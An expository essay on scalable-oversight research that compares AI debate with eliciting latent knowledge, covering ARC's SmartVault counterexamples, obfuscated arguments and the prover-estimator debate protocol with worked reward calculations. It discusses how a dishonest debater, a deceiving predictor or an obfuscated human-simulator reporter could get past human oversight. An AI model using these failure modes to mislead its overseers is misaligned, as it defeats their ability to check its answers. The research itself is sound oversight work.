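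Debate could still work when each passage provides only a little evidence, if the debaters could list the passages and say what each one contributed. They could then dispute the total by repeated halving, as Alice and Bob did when they counted primes. But a trained model may not have such a list. Each passage slightly changed many parameters during training, and what remains is a general ability to translate. An honest debater would then have to argue, as in the 2022 exchange, that the model predicts text well and that, according to the model, the word means "rent". The judge can test the predictions, but checking the second claim would require a trustworthy way to interpret the model, which is what ELK is supposed to provide.

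The table compares three situations in which a model knows the answer to a question. The second column refers to debate under the 2020 rules, and the third to the kind of protocol Barnes had in mind.

| What the model can offer in support of its answer | Can debate establish the answer? | Can it do so if the judge can recognise scrutable arguments? | Does ELK require a truthful answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
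| A short argument that the judge can check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large, fragile argument in which the debaters would find any flaw | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| No argument that a person could follow | No | No | Yes |

ELK therefore covers more of what a model already knows than debate does. Barnes thought cases like translation might be relatively rare, but gave no estimate.

### ARC's view of debate

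ARC's report gives debate an indirect role. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants, trained by debate or a similar method, that teach people as much as possible about how the world works. A person with this help operates the vault, tries tricks that would fool a less informed observer, and records what really happened. Developers use these records to train the reporter. A reporter that imitates the less informed observer would get some of these cases wrong, so training would penalize it.

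The records would still cover only tricks that people can come to understand. Christiano and colleagues object that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, and it may acquire some knowledge with fewer resources than any process that also explains the knowledge to people. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might take far fewer resources than training a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does.

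This matters because ARC wants a solution to ELK that needs only a little more computation than training the original system. With so little extra computation, the assistants might not be able to bring people's understanding up to the predictor's level. Training could then produce a reporter that answers as the best-informed person would. It would make no detectable mistakes in training, but it would miss any tampering that relied on something that person did not understand. Christiano and colleagues give no figures for the two amounts of computation. They say only that the difference is plausible, and they accept that the objection would fail if someone showed that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can.

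*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* replies that cost should hardly matter to someone guarding a diamond. It imagines guests at a yacht party mocking a friend who lost a diamond after refusing to pay five times more for a vault based on debate. The post also suggests that debaters could argue about the vault's actions themselves, which would leave no separate, more knowledgeable system for the reporter to keep up with. This is a fair criticism of the SmartVault story, but Christiano and colleagues worry that systems that choose incomprehensible plans may turn out to be very effective. Someone would then have a strong incentive to build one, even if a more expensive alternative existed.

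A reader of the report asked whether ARC knew of a solution whose only drawback was that it needed a great deal of computing power. Someone who worked on the report replied that using debate to do science does seem to work with enough computing power, but that they did not know how to solve the whole problem with computation alone. The debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and people might never discover some of the facts that gradient descent finds.

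The report also points to an obstacle unrelated to the resources debate requires. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention an unusual form of debate in which participants propose whole models of the world and people evaluate them against the training data. People could then adopt a model found by gradient descent without rediscovering its contents themselves. But in the worst case, the model that predicts best has no parts corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues raise this difficulty about a closely related proposal, and it seems to apply here too. The judge would have good grounds to trust the model's forecasts of what the camera will show, but still could not use the model to find out whether the diamond is in the room.

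Another reader asked why debate does not solve ELK. The reader suggested training the reporter to give the truthful argument most likely to change a person's mind, and keeping it truthful by limiting it to video of the vault from another angle. The respondent declined to discuss debate in general and answered only this proposal, arguing that a predictor that has learned to deceive the people watching could also learn to deceive in ways the reporter's video would not show.

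Christiano and colleagues do not dismiss debate for less demanding purposes. They write that people who are optimistic about alignment hope debate and similar techniques will be good enough for weaker AI systems, which will then help to solve the problem for stronger ones. They also describe a way for debate to use ELK. Two AI systems debate which of two people should make a decision, and each supports its predictions by questioning a model that ELK has made truthful. The debate can then end at facts that the judge has no other way to check.

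### Worst-case and average-case standards

ARC applies a much stricter standard to ELK than debate usually has to meet. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. They fear that a method suited to human-level AI could stop working soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to develop another. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved by this standard.

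The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* applies this standard to proposals that tried to catch human simulators by looking for structural similarities between the reporter and an accurate predictor of human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was an obfuscated human simulator, deliberately rewritten in a more complicated form so that nobody could easily adapt it to another task. (In debate, "obfuscated" describes an argument rather than a program.) Training might be very unlikely to produce such a reporter, but the possibility is enough to show that these proposals offer no worst-case guarantee.

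Debate has a more practical aim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* groups it with methods that use improving AI capabilities to amplify the reward signal from human judgement. A reward signal can be useful even if it contains errors. If judges reach the right verdict in 99 of 100 debates, and the debaters cannot predict or cause the errors, honest debaters get more reward on average.

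Other researchers aim for something in between. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk at an alignment workshop, describes the goal as a method whose answers people can trust whenever it appears to have produced one, even if it can't answer every question. This goal is stricter than good average performance, since a confident wrong answer counts as a failure, but weaker than ELK, because the method may leave a question unanswered even when the model knows the answer.

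The strongest reason to want more than good average accuracy from a judge is that AI systems search for plans that score well. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one plan in a million, and those plans look better than all the others. On plans chosen at random, the judge is right 99.9999% of the time. But a system that examines three million random plans and carries out the best-looking one has about a 95% chance of carrying out a wrongly approved plan.

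An average-case guarantee would still give a good deal of protection here if the average were taken over the plans the system actually selects, but a guarantee about randomly drawn plans gives little. Developers could try to get closer to the more useful guarantee by holding debates about the selected plans throughout training, though they would still have to worry about plans that the system first considers after training ends.

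### Easy and hard special cases

Debate might work without a solution to ELK even if every question it must settle were also an ELK question. Solving ELK would then be enough for debate, but it might not be necessary, because part of a hard problem can be easy. For example, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor every large number quickly, yet about 77% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and anyone can find one of those factors in moments. Similarly, the impossibility theorem that Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved concerns guarantees that a system will report its beliefs honestly. It does not show that dishonest debaters can win every game developers might design.

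To show that debate is as hard as ELK, someone would have to argue the reverse, that a working debate protocol could answer any ELK question. The most ambitious version of debate could do this, because it would lead judges to the right answer whenever the debaters knew it. Developers could then solve ELK by putting each question to a debate. Barnes and Christiano described a goal close to this, learning everything a model knows. A protocol that works only for certain kinds of argument, and gives no verdict on anything else, would not solve ELK, so it could be much easier to build.

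The factoring example also supports the counterargument that if developers narrow debate's task until it no longer resembles ELK, they may also remove the questions they wanted debate for. RSA relies on products of two large primes because the easy factoring methods fail on them, and being able to factor even numbers doesn't help break it. Handling only the easy cases may be just as unhelpful in debate. People can check short arguments with little assistance, and random checks are enough for robust ones. Debate could help most with questions whose arguments are large and fragile, which are the questions where obfuscation is a threat.

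How much this matters depends on which questions supervisors need to answer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a complicated factory that AI systems are building in Tanzania and that might be making tiny drones intended to kill everyone. An honest debater might be able to point to a purchase order or show the judge the design of one machine, and debate could then expose the plan without a solution to ELK. But if the only sign of danger is in a predictor's internal model of what the finished machines will do, the debater, like Ray's barrister, has a short true claim and no way to prove it.

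## The case that credences need not be truthful reports

A judge would not need to know what the debaters believe if the rules gave debaters little to gain from obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to write such rules. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each one a credence. The prover earns rewards mainly by predicting whether particular credences are too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, the prover can't find the estimator's mistakes either, and gains almost nothing by making the argument.

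Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the protocol in June 2025 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found and fixed an error in the main theorem that came from how the first version defined stability. The corrected version of July 2026 lists all six as authors.

### Scored credences in the 2020 rules

Debaters already stated credences under the 2020 rules of Barnes and Christiano, so credences alone were not new. Those credences were scored with a proper scoring rule, and each answer was conditional on earlier ones. Debaters also had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. If only one side was willing to do this, it chose the branch. If both were willing, one of them was picked at random to choose, and if neither was, the debate ended. The deduction discouraged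 dishonest debaters from returning to the same question indefinitely.

These rules let an honest debater express exactly what he knows. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 1,024 subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives the first subclaim a credence of 1,023/1,024. Each later credence assumes that all the earlier subclaims are true, so his thousandth is 24/25 and his last is 0. Their product is zero, which correctly expresses his certainty that at least one subclaim is false.

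None of this helps the judge find the false subclaim. Bob can accept a penalty to choose a branch, but he has no reason to prefer one branch to another.

Prover-estimator debate moves this difficulty to Alice. In earlier protocols her opponent chose which subclaim to dispute, but here Alice chooses after seeing Bob's credences for all of them. She also has to say whether the credence she disputes is too high or too low. Bob only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where a mistake might be.

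*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the change with code review. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a large, tangled program, but can estimate which parts are likely to contain one and ask for tests of those parts. If the code fails in a way that neither the programmer nor the reviewer can readily identify, the reviewer can give low probabilities to the claims that its parts work. The programmer has no reliable way to show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

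### Rounds and rewards

The debate has an opening, followed by rounds numbered downward from *d* to 0, where *d* is the number of times Alice splits a claim. In the opening, Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives his credence in it. A trusted random draw then comes out "true" with the probability Bob gave, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round from *d* to 1 has the same steps:

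1. Alice bets on Bob's credence in the current claim, *p*. She chooses *a* = 1 if she thinks *p* is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if she thinks it is about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination, using Bob's probabilities. A fixed rule works out whether the current claim would be true in that case. The outcome is 1 if it would be and 0 if it would not.
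5. Alice receives *r*<sup>*k*</sup> · *a* · (outcome − *p*), where *k* is the number of the round, and Bob loses the same amount.
6. Alice chooses one subclaim to be the next claim. Bob's credence in it, added up from his probabilities in step 3, becomes the new *p*.

In round 0, the claim is a leaf. Alice still bets on Bob's credence, but the human judge decides the outcome. Alice has to state the part of her argument that the leaf concerns without seeing the rest of the debate, so her answers at all the possible leaves must belong to one consistent argument. Cross-examination had a similar purpose in 2020.

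The ratio *r* equals 1/ρ, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that limits how sensitive an honest prover's argument may be to small changes in Bob's credences. Since *r* is less than 1 and *k* decreases, the stakes rise towards the end of the debate. The table shows the stakes for ρ = 2 and *d* = 2.

| Stage | What decides the reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Whether a draw from Bob's credence in the main claim matches Alice's answer | 1/8 |
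| Round 2 | Bob's credence in the main claim against his credences for its subclaims | 1/4 |
| Round 1 | Bob's credence in the chosen subclaim against his credences for its own subclaims | 1/2 |
| Round 0 | Bob's credence in the leaf against the judge's decision | 1 |

The stakes rise to protect an honest prover. If Bob gives consistently false credences, she may lose a little in each early round, but she wins back more when Bob starts telling the truth or when the judge contradicts him.

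Until round 0, the rules compare Bob's credences only with each other. Suppose he gives a claim 60%, and his credences for its subclaims then imply 70%. If Alice bet that 60% was too low, she gains 0.1 on average, times the multiplier for that round. She has to bet before she sees Bob's credences for the subclaims, so she profits only if she can predict how he will change his mind. Bob can therefore revise his view during the argument without losing on average, unless Alice could have foreseen the direction of the revision.

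### A bet on one subclaim in four

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims that a judge can decide. The claim is true only if all four subclaims are true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each subclaim a credence of 3/4.

Alice picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's credence is too low. There is a 3/4 chance that the subclaim is true, in which case she gains 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. There is a 1/4 chance that it is false, in which case she loses 3/4. Her average gain is

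3/4 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.

Betting "too high" reverses the two payments and also averages zero. She can do better only if she knows something about where the false subclaim is. If the subclaim she picks has probability *t* of being true, her best bet earns, on average, the difference between *t* and 3/4.

| What Alice knows about the false subclaim | A best bet | Chance that the chosen subclaim is true | Average gain |
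|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any bet on any subclaim | 75% | 0 |
| There is a 60% chance that it is the first or second | "Too high" on the first | 70% | 0.05 |
| It is certainly the first or second | "Too high" on the first | 50% | 0.25 |
| It is the first | "Too high" on the first | 0% | 0.75 |

Alice can therefore make money only by betting on what she knows about the flaw in her own argument. If Bob knows as much as she does, he can prevent that too. For example, if both know that the false subclaim is the first or second, he gives each of those a credence of 1/2 and the other two a credence of 1, and her average gain is again zero.

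In step 3, Bob gives probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims because separate credences would misrepresent what he knows. He is certain that the main claim is false, so he gives it a credence of 0. If the draw treated his credences of 3/4 in each of the four subclaims as independent, all four would come out true about 32% of the time. Alice could then bet that his credence of 0 was too low, and gain 0.32 on average before the multiplier. Bob avoids this by giving a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations with exactly one false subclaim. Every draw then contains a false subclaim, so the outcome always agrees with his credence of 0. The joint distribution serves the same purpose as the 2020 rule that made each answer conditional on earlier ones.

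Bob can do the same if Alice splits again. Suppose she divides one of the subclaims into four parts, exactly one of which is false if the subclaim is false, and none if it is true. Bob gives probability 3/4 to all four parts being true and divides the remaining 1/4 equally among the four combinations with one false part. This matches his earlier credence of 3/4 in the subclaim and gives each part a credence of 15/16. If Alice cannot tell which of the 16 leaves is false, she gains nothing on average by betting on one of them.

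With the multipliers in the earlier table, Alice's expected total for this debate is zero. Because Bob's credence in the main claim is 0, she gets no opening reward, and her later bets cannot make up for it. If Alice chooses blindly, the debate reaches the false leaf only one time in 16, so Bob probably never exposes the flaw. She still has a reason not to obfuscate, because she could have earned 1/8 by answering the original question correctly and supporting her answer with a suitable argument.

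This could also make training faster. In older debate, an honest Bob who picks branches at random has to run about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates before he finds one flaw. With four subclaims per split and ten splits, that is about a million debates. Under the new rules, the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks roughly as 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 2, a useful training signal would take on the order of a thousand debates. The improvement depends on honest arguments having a ρ much smaller than *q*.

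Alice's bets also keep Bob from doubting everything. If all four subclaims are true and he gives each a credence of 3/4, an Alice who knows they are true bets that each credence is "too low" and gains 1/4 per bet. But Bob could spread the same total doubt over a thousand subclaims and lose only about a thousandth per bet. This is why completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover wins, requires stable arguments.

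### The soundness theorem

The calculation above assumed a convenient kind of ignorance, in which every leaf was equally likely to be the false one. Real provers might know a little about some subclaims, a lot about others, and how some of them are related. The main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Theorem 6.1, covers any prover strategy from a given set. It applies to questions where the right answer, whether "yes" or "no", has an argument that a person could in principle check step by step. For every such prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to

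(probability that the prover's answer is correct) / ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

where η is a margin of error that can be as small as one likes, although the estimator has to do more computation to achieve a smaller one. This is the soundness half of the theorem. The averages are over the questions asked and the random draws. It does not require Alice's arguments to be stable, or anyone to be able to solve the subclaims she chooses.

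With ρ = 2 and *d* = 2, a prover who always answers incorrectly can earn at most η on average. One who is right 60% of the time can earn at most 0.075 + η, and one who is always right at most 0.125 + η. The part of each limit other than η comes from the opening. Bob's credences should match Alice's answers about as often as those answers are correct, so on average she receives the 1/8 reward on about that fraction of questions. Her bets in the later rounds can add at most η.

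The proof depends on credences that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. Imagine a test that looks at a question, Bob's probabilities for the subclaims and a list of answers saying which subclaims are true. The list contains either the real answers or answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. The test returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's credences are indistinguishable from the truth, within a tolerance δ, if for every test in a given family

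| average result with the real answers − average result with answers drawn from Bob's credences | < δ.

The family consists of tests that Alice could run with a little extra computation. One test picks the subclaim she would bet on and returns 1 if the list marks it true and 0 if false. In the example with four subclaims, this test averages 3/4 on lists drawn from Bob's credences. If Alice has no idea where the flaw is, it also averages 3/4 on the real answers. If she always picks the false subclaim, it averages 0 on the real answers, and the gap of 3/4 equals what she would earn by betting "too high". Indistinguishability at every level of the debate therefore limits how much she can earn from all her bets together.

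Whether credences meet the definition depends on who tests them. A prover who cannot factor the number cannot distinguish credences of 50% for the two halves of a range from the truth, but a prover who made the number by multiplying two primes and remembered them could.

The theorem still provides an estimator for that second prover, because it fixes Alice's strategy first and then fits Bob's to it. Bob's calculation can also query Alice's strategy as often as needed, so he can find out how she would bet on each half of the range and correct his credences if her bets carry information. Alice earns nothing from her secret unless she uses it to bet, and if she does, Bob can learn it from her bets. Either way, he does not need her to report it truthfully.

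The proof constructs a suitable Bob by correcting his credences step by step. Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. With four subclaims there are 16 combinations, so each subclaim starts at 1/2. Three of the four subclaims are true, so Alice would gain 1/4 on average by betting "too low" on any of the four. The procedure shifts Bob's probabilities in the direction this bet favours, then looks for another profitable test. In this example, it brings each credence close to 3/4. It stops when no remaining test would reveal a gap of δ or more. The number of corrections grows at most in proportion to the number of combinations divided by δ<sup>2</sup>.

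Each correction uses the real answers, so nobody could run the procedure on the questions for which people want debate, but its result is a calculation of limited size that does not need them. The size of Bob's calculation, counting each call to Alice as one step, grows in proportion to

*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup>,

where *n* is the length of the question. The first two factors together are 128 for two subclaims per split, 16,384 for four and about 11 billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

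The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true in the usual complexity-theory sense, but the difference may be large in practice. Suppose again that ρ = 2 and *d* = 2, with four subclaims per split. The limits for a prover who is always right and one who is right 99% of the time differ by 0.00125, so η has to be below that to separate them. Even at η = 0.00125, the expression is about 42 billion times the length of the question. This is an upper bound from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less. The bound still shows that Bob does not have to search the entire tree of arguments or factor a large number from scratch.

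### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

The reduction to ELK assumes that a judge can reliably reject a large argument for a false conclusion only if a debater locates a flaw in it. This assumption fails in prover-estimator debate. In the example with 16 leaves, nobody finds the false leaf, but Alice still does worse than she would have by answering correctly with a suitable argument. The rewards discourage the bad argument, although a person reading the transcript might learn nothing about where it goes wrong.

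The debaters' private beliefs can remain as hard to check as the reduction supposes, because the judge never has to ask whether Bob believes the conclusion is false, or whether he would have found a flaw if there had been one. Bob sets his credences, Alice bets against them, and the payoff depends only on the bets, the random draws and one human decision at the end. The claim that debate *needs* a solution to ELK assumed that only the debaters' reports could separate good arguments from bad ones, but Alice's average winnings can also do so.

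An estimator's credence need not be a statement of any kind, although a person who says "75%" normally means that they are 75% confident. Developers could ask a language model the same question many times and use the fraction of "true" answers as its credence, or they could use the probability the model gives to "true" as its next word. Two estimators that produce the same numbers receive the same rewards, even if one knows much more than the other.

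The new rewards also give Bob less incentive than the 2020 rules did to state his actual probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, he gets his best average score by stating them, whatever his opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, his best choice depends on Alice. Suppose she always bets "too low". If only the leaf counted, Bob could say 100% for each of the four subclaims, although he believes that one is false. Alice would win nothing on the three true ones and lose 1 on the false one, so Bob would gain 1/4 on average from credences he does not hold. Alice can stop this by betting "too high" instead, so the pressure on Bob to give accurate credences comes from a prover who is ready to exploit his errors.

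Bob's credences are also only a means of getting Alice to answer the original question correctly, which is what developers ultimately want from the debate. Bob's job is to keep her from gaining by answering wrongly. If his credences do that while leaving out some of what he knows, developers still get everything the protocol was meant to provide. An ELK reporter with the same gaps would have failed, because its answers are themselves what developers want.

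This reply leaves another part of the reduction largely intact. The protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones, and it rejects both. Alice's low winnings on such arguments show that she has not earned the judge's trust, but not whether her conclusion is false. The reply also assumes that the verdict at the leaf is correct. If human judges make predictable mistakes there, Bob might do better by predicting those mistakes than by tracking the truth.

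### Calibration, indistinguishability and truthful reports

The protocol requires more of Bob than calibration. Suppose he gives 90% to a set of claims of which only half are true. Alice can gain 0.4 on average by betting "too high" whenever she sees 90%, even if she doesn't understand the claims. So if Alice can notice patterns in his numbers, Bob has to be close to calibrated on the claims she selects.

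But calibration would not be enough to protect him. Suppose half of the debates are about simple sums and half are about factoring. Each debate has four subclaims, one of which is false. Alice can spot the false subclaim in the debates about sums but not in those about factoring. Bob has a secret method for factoring, so he can spot it in both. The table compares three ways he could set his credences.

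| Bob's credences | Calibrated? | Does Alice fail to profit? | Do they report all that Bob knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 for every subclaim in every debate | Yes | No, she gains 3/4 in each debate about sums | No |
| Correct answers (0 or 1) for sums, 3/4 for factoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct answers (0 or 1) in every debate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row satisfies the protocol but not ELK. Bob knows where the factor is and behaves as though he didn't. Alice cannot locate it, so her bets on the subclaims average zero whether he gives 3/4 or the correct answers, and they give him no reason to share what he knows.

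Calibration and the protocol's requirement are both forms of indistinguishability. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) describe calibration as indistinguishability between the real world and the world that a predictor's probabilities describe. Different measures of calibration correspond to different sets of tests for telling the two worlds apart. Ordinary calibration needs only a simple test, which groups claims by credence and counts how many in each group are true. Prover-estimator debate adds every test that Alice could carry out with a little extra computation.

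Multicalibration lies between the two. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains that researchers first proposed it as a standard of fairness between groups of people. It requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and it implies ordinary calibration if one of the groups is the entire population. Its strictness depends on the groups. In the example, Bob's credence of 3/4 in every subclaim is still calibrated on the sums and the factoring questions separately, because three-quarters of the subclaims in each half are true. It fails multicalibration if the collection includes the group "subclaims in sums that Alice would call false", because Bob gives those 3/4 and none of them is true.

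The proof uses, with small changes, the notion of indistinguishability from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. They illustrate it with a medical audit. A board receives patients' files with either the patients' actual outcomes five years later or outcomes drawn from a model's predictions. The model passes if the board cannot tell which it has received.

Dwork and colleagues define four increasingly demanding levels of this requirement and show that the lower two correspond closely to multicalibration and a weaker relative, multiaccuracy. They prove, under plausible assumptions, that a predictor at the upper two levels may need vastly more computation than the tests it has to pass. The prover-estimator proof constructs a Bob whose calculation is not vastly larger than Alice's, so its requirement belongs with the lower levels. This matters to the case against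 the reduction because a much stricter demand on Bob's credences could have brought back the intractable work the protocol is supposed to spare him.

The ranking from calibration through indistinguishability to truthful reporting assumes that Bob knows at least as much as Alice. A sincere Bob who knows less, for instance because he cannot do sums, may believe that each subclaim has a 3/4 chance of being true, and Alice will then win 3/4 from him every time. He is still honest by the definition that Friedl, Ward and colleagues use, since his reports match his beliefs. The protocol would need him to be better informed, whereas in ELK his ignorance would be a limit on what there is to elicit.

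Calibration and indistinguishability are also both averages over the questions asked. No bet at a leaf can gain more than 1, so if Alice can exploit Bob's credences on only one question in a thousand, she adds at most 0.001 to her average winnings from those bets. A tolerance of 0.01 would allow this, even if Bob was completely wrong on that question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore does not guarantee that the judge can tell which debater is right in every debate. The payoff in a single debate indicates only imperfectly who was right, and the theorem concerns the average payoff a prover would receive in training. A reporter that lied on that one question would fail ARC's worst-case standard if the question was a clear case.

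## True arguments that a cautious estimator rejects

Prover-estimator debate stops a dishonest prover from profiting, but an honest prover can also lose. If a true argument depends on every one of its parts, the estimator can doubt each part slightly and reject the conclusion, leaving the prover no large error to bet against. People disagree about how much this matters. Some think a protocol that stops liars has dealt with obfuscation. Others argue that a judge could always stop liars by ignoring long arguments, and that the hard part was accepting the long arguments that are true.

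### What an honest prover can expect

The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says when honesty pays. Alice has to know the right answer to the main question and to every subclaim she uses, and her argument has to be stable. Suppose each of these conditions holds on at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of them, an honest prover can earn an average of at least

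1 / ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>,

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. As before, *d* is the number of times Alice splits a claim. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 2 the guaranteed average is 1/8, which is the opening reward for a correct answer that Bob accepts.

The number ρ measures stability. Take one split and the true answers to its subclaims, and consider any joint distribution over answers that gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every such distribution and every ε,

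probability that the conclusion comes out wrong ≤ ρ · ε.

If ρ is 2 and Bob's credence in each subclaim is within 5 percentage points of the truth, his credences can imply at most a 10% chance of the wrong conclusion. Every split the debate might reach has to meet this condition.

Alice's winning strategy is simple. She always bets in the direction of the truth, and she always picks the subclaim where Bob's credence is furthest off. Let *e*<sub>*k*</sub> be Bob's error about the claim under discussion in round *k*, so that *e*<sub>*d*</sub> is his error about the main claim. In round *k* Alice wins *e*<sub>*k*</sub>, minus the chance that Bob's new credences produce the same wrong conclusion, all times the stakes for that round. Stability limits that chance to ρ · *e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. The stakes are ρ times higher in the next round, so whatever Bob saves by keeping up a lie, he pays back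 one round later. When the rounds are added together, almost everything cancels:

Alice's average total ≥ 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *e*<sub>*d*</sub> · (1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> − 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>).

The last term is never negative, so Bob does best when his error about the main claim is zero.

### Twenty steps and twenty-one pieces of evidence

Suppose a true claim rests on 20 steps, all of which must hold. Bob gives the first step a credence of 0.95, and gives each later step 0.95 on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. His credence in the claim is then 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36, so he disbelieves a true claim even though he is nearly right about every step.

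Now suppose the claim is true if most of 21 pieces of evidence hold up, and in fact all of them do. Bob gives each piece an independent 5% chance of failing. The claim fails only if at least 11 pieces fail, and the chance of that is about one in a billion, so his credence in the claim stays very close to 1.

The rules let Bob choose a joint distribution, so his doubts don't have to be independent. He can give a probability of 1/20 to each of the 20 combinations with exactly one false step. Each step still has a credence of 0.95, but the conclusion has a credence of 0. With the 21 pieces of evidence, he does the most damage by having exactly 11 fail whenever any do. Each piece has a 5% chance of failing, so 1.05 fail on average, and a majority can fail at most 1.05/11 of the time, or 9.5%.

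| | All 20 steps must hold | Most of 21 pieces must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the conclusion, independent doubts of 5% | 0.36 | 0.999999999 |
| Credence in the conclusion, most damaging doubts of 5% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Smallest ρ for which the split is stable | 20 | 21/11, about 1.9 |

The July 2026 correction addressed this difference by defining stability with the overall probability of each step, where the first version of the paper had used conditional probabilities. When Bob spreads his doubt over the 20 combinations, his conditional credences run from 19/20 for the first step down to 0 for the last, so a definition limited to small conditional errors does not cover him. Yet Alice can win only 0.05 by betting on any one step, because her bet depends on that step's overall probability.

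With one split and ρ = 2, for example, the opening counts for 1/4 in the rewards, the first round for 1/2 and the leaf for 1.

| What Bob does about the true claim | Alice's average total, 20 steps | Alice's average total, 21 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it and every part a credence of 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives it 0 and every part 0.95, with the most damaging pattern of doubt | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With the 20 steps, every draw from Bob's probabilities contains a false step, which agrees with his credence of 0 in the conclusion. Alice wins nothing until the leaf, where she wins only 0.05. With the 21 pieces of evidence, the conclusion is true in at least 90% of draws from Bob's probabilities, so Alice wins about 0.45 in the first round and 0.05 at the leaf. Bob therefore does better to accept the claim when it rests on the evidence and to deny it when it rests on the steps, even if he knows the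 claim is true.

### The price of a fragile argument

Developers could admit the 20-step argument by setting ρ to 20. Any split into *q* subclaims is *q*-stable, because the chance that at least one answer is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. So the theorem does not strictly exclude any true argument whose subclaims Alice can answer. But admitting some of them greatly lowers the honest prover's guaranteed reward, which is 1/400 with ρ = 20 and one split.

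Smaller splits do not avoid this problem. Alice could divide a proof of about a million steps in half 20 times. Each split is 2-stable, but the guaranteed reward is only 1/2<sup>21</sup>, or less than one in two million. A useful training signal would take something like a million debates, and the judge could check every step of the proof with the same effort.

Theorem 6.2 in the same paper shows how much the trained model's accuracy can depend on stability. In an equilibrium where Alice settles on a strategy and Bob responds well to it, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that knowledge and stability each fail on at most ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of them. To guarantee accuracy above 95% with ρ = 2 and *d* = 2, the theorem requires stable arguments for all but one question in 800. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, the figure is one in about 410,000. The allowance is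 small because an honest Alice can lose as much as 1 on a leaf, while in the first case she is sure of earning only 1/8. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so training might tolerate many more exceptions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety. If too few questions have stable arguments, Alice's average payoff stays low, and developers can see that training has not succeeded. They then know not to trust the model as a whole, but they don't know which of its answers are right and still need another way to settle the questions.

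Refusing fragile arguments can also be reasonable when people judge the steps. If a judge has a 99% chance of being right about each of 20 steps, independently, the chance of being right about all of them is only 82%. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgement at every step and fails if one step is wrong. But a model may have much better grounds for the conclusion than the argument it can show a person.

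### Independent evidence

The 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper offered a way to find stable arguments. According to its Theorem 8.3, an argument has a stable version if every human judgement at the bottom of it has enough independent evidence behind it. Brown-Cohen and Irving trace the construction to John von Neumann's work on error correction by majority vote. A machine with unreliable parts can do each step several times and keep the most common result. Similarly, Alice can replace one judgement with a vote over many pieces of evidence, so that a mistake about one piece is outvoted before it affects the rest of the argument.

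This works very well when the doubts are independent. If each of the 20 steps rests on a vote over 21 pieces of evidence, and Bob has a 5% doubt about each piece, his doubt about the conclusion falls from 64% to about two in a hundred million.

The July 2026 version no longer contains the theorem, and under the corrected definition the construction does not fix a chain of this kind. The split into 20 steps still has ρ = 20, no matter how much evidence is added below it. Bob can say that exactly one step rests on bad evidence, with 11 of its 21 pieces false, and that he has no idea which. Each of the 420 pieces then gets a credence of about 97.4%, and the conclusion gets 0. Extra evidence helps most when it bears directly on the conclusion.

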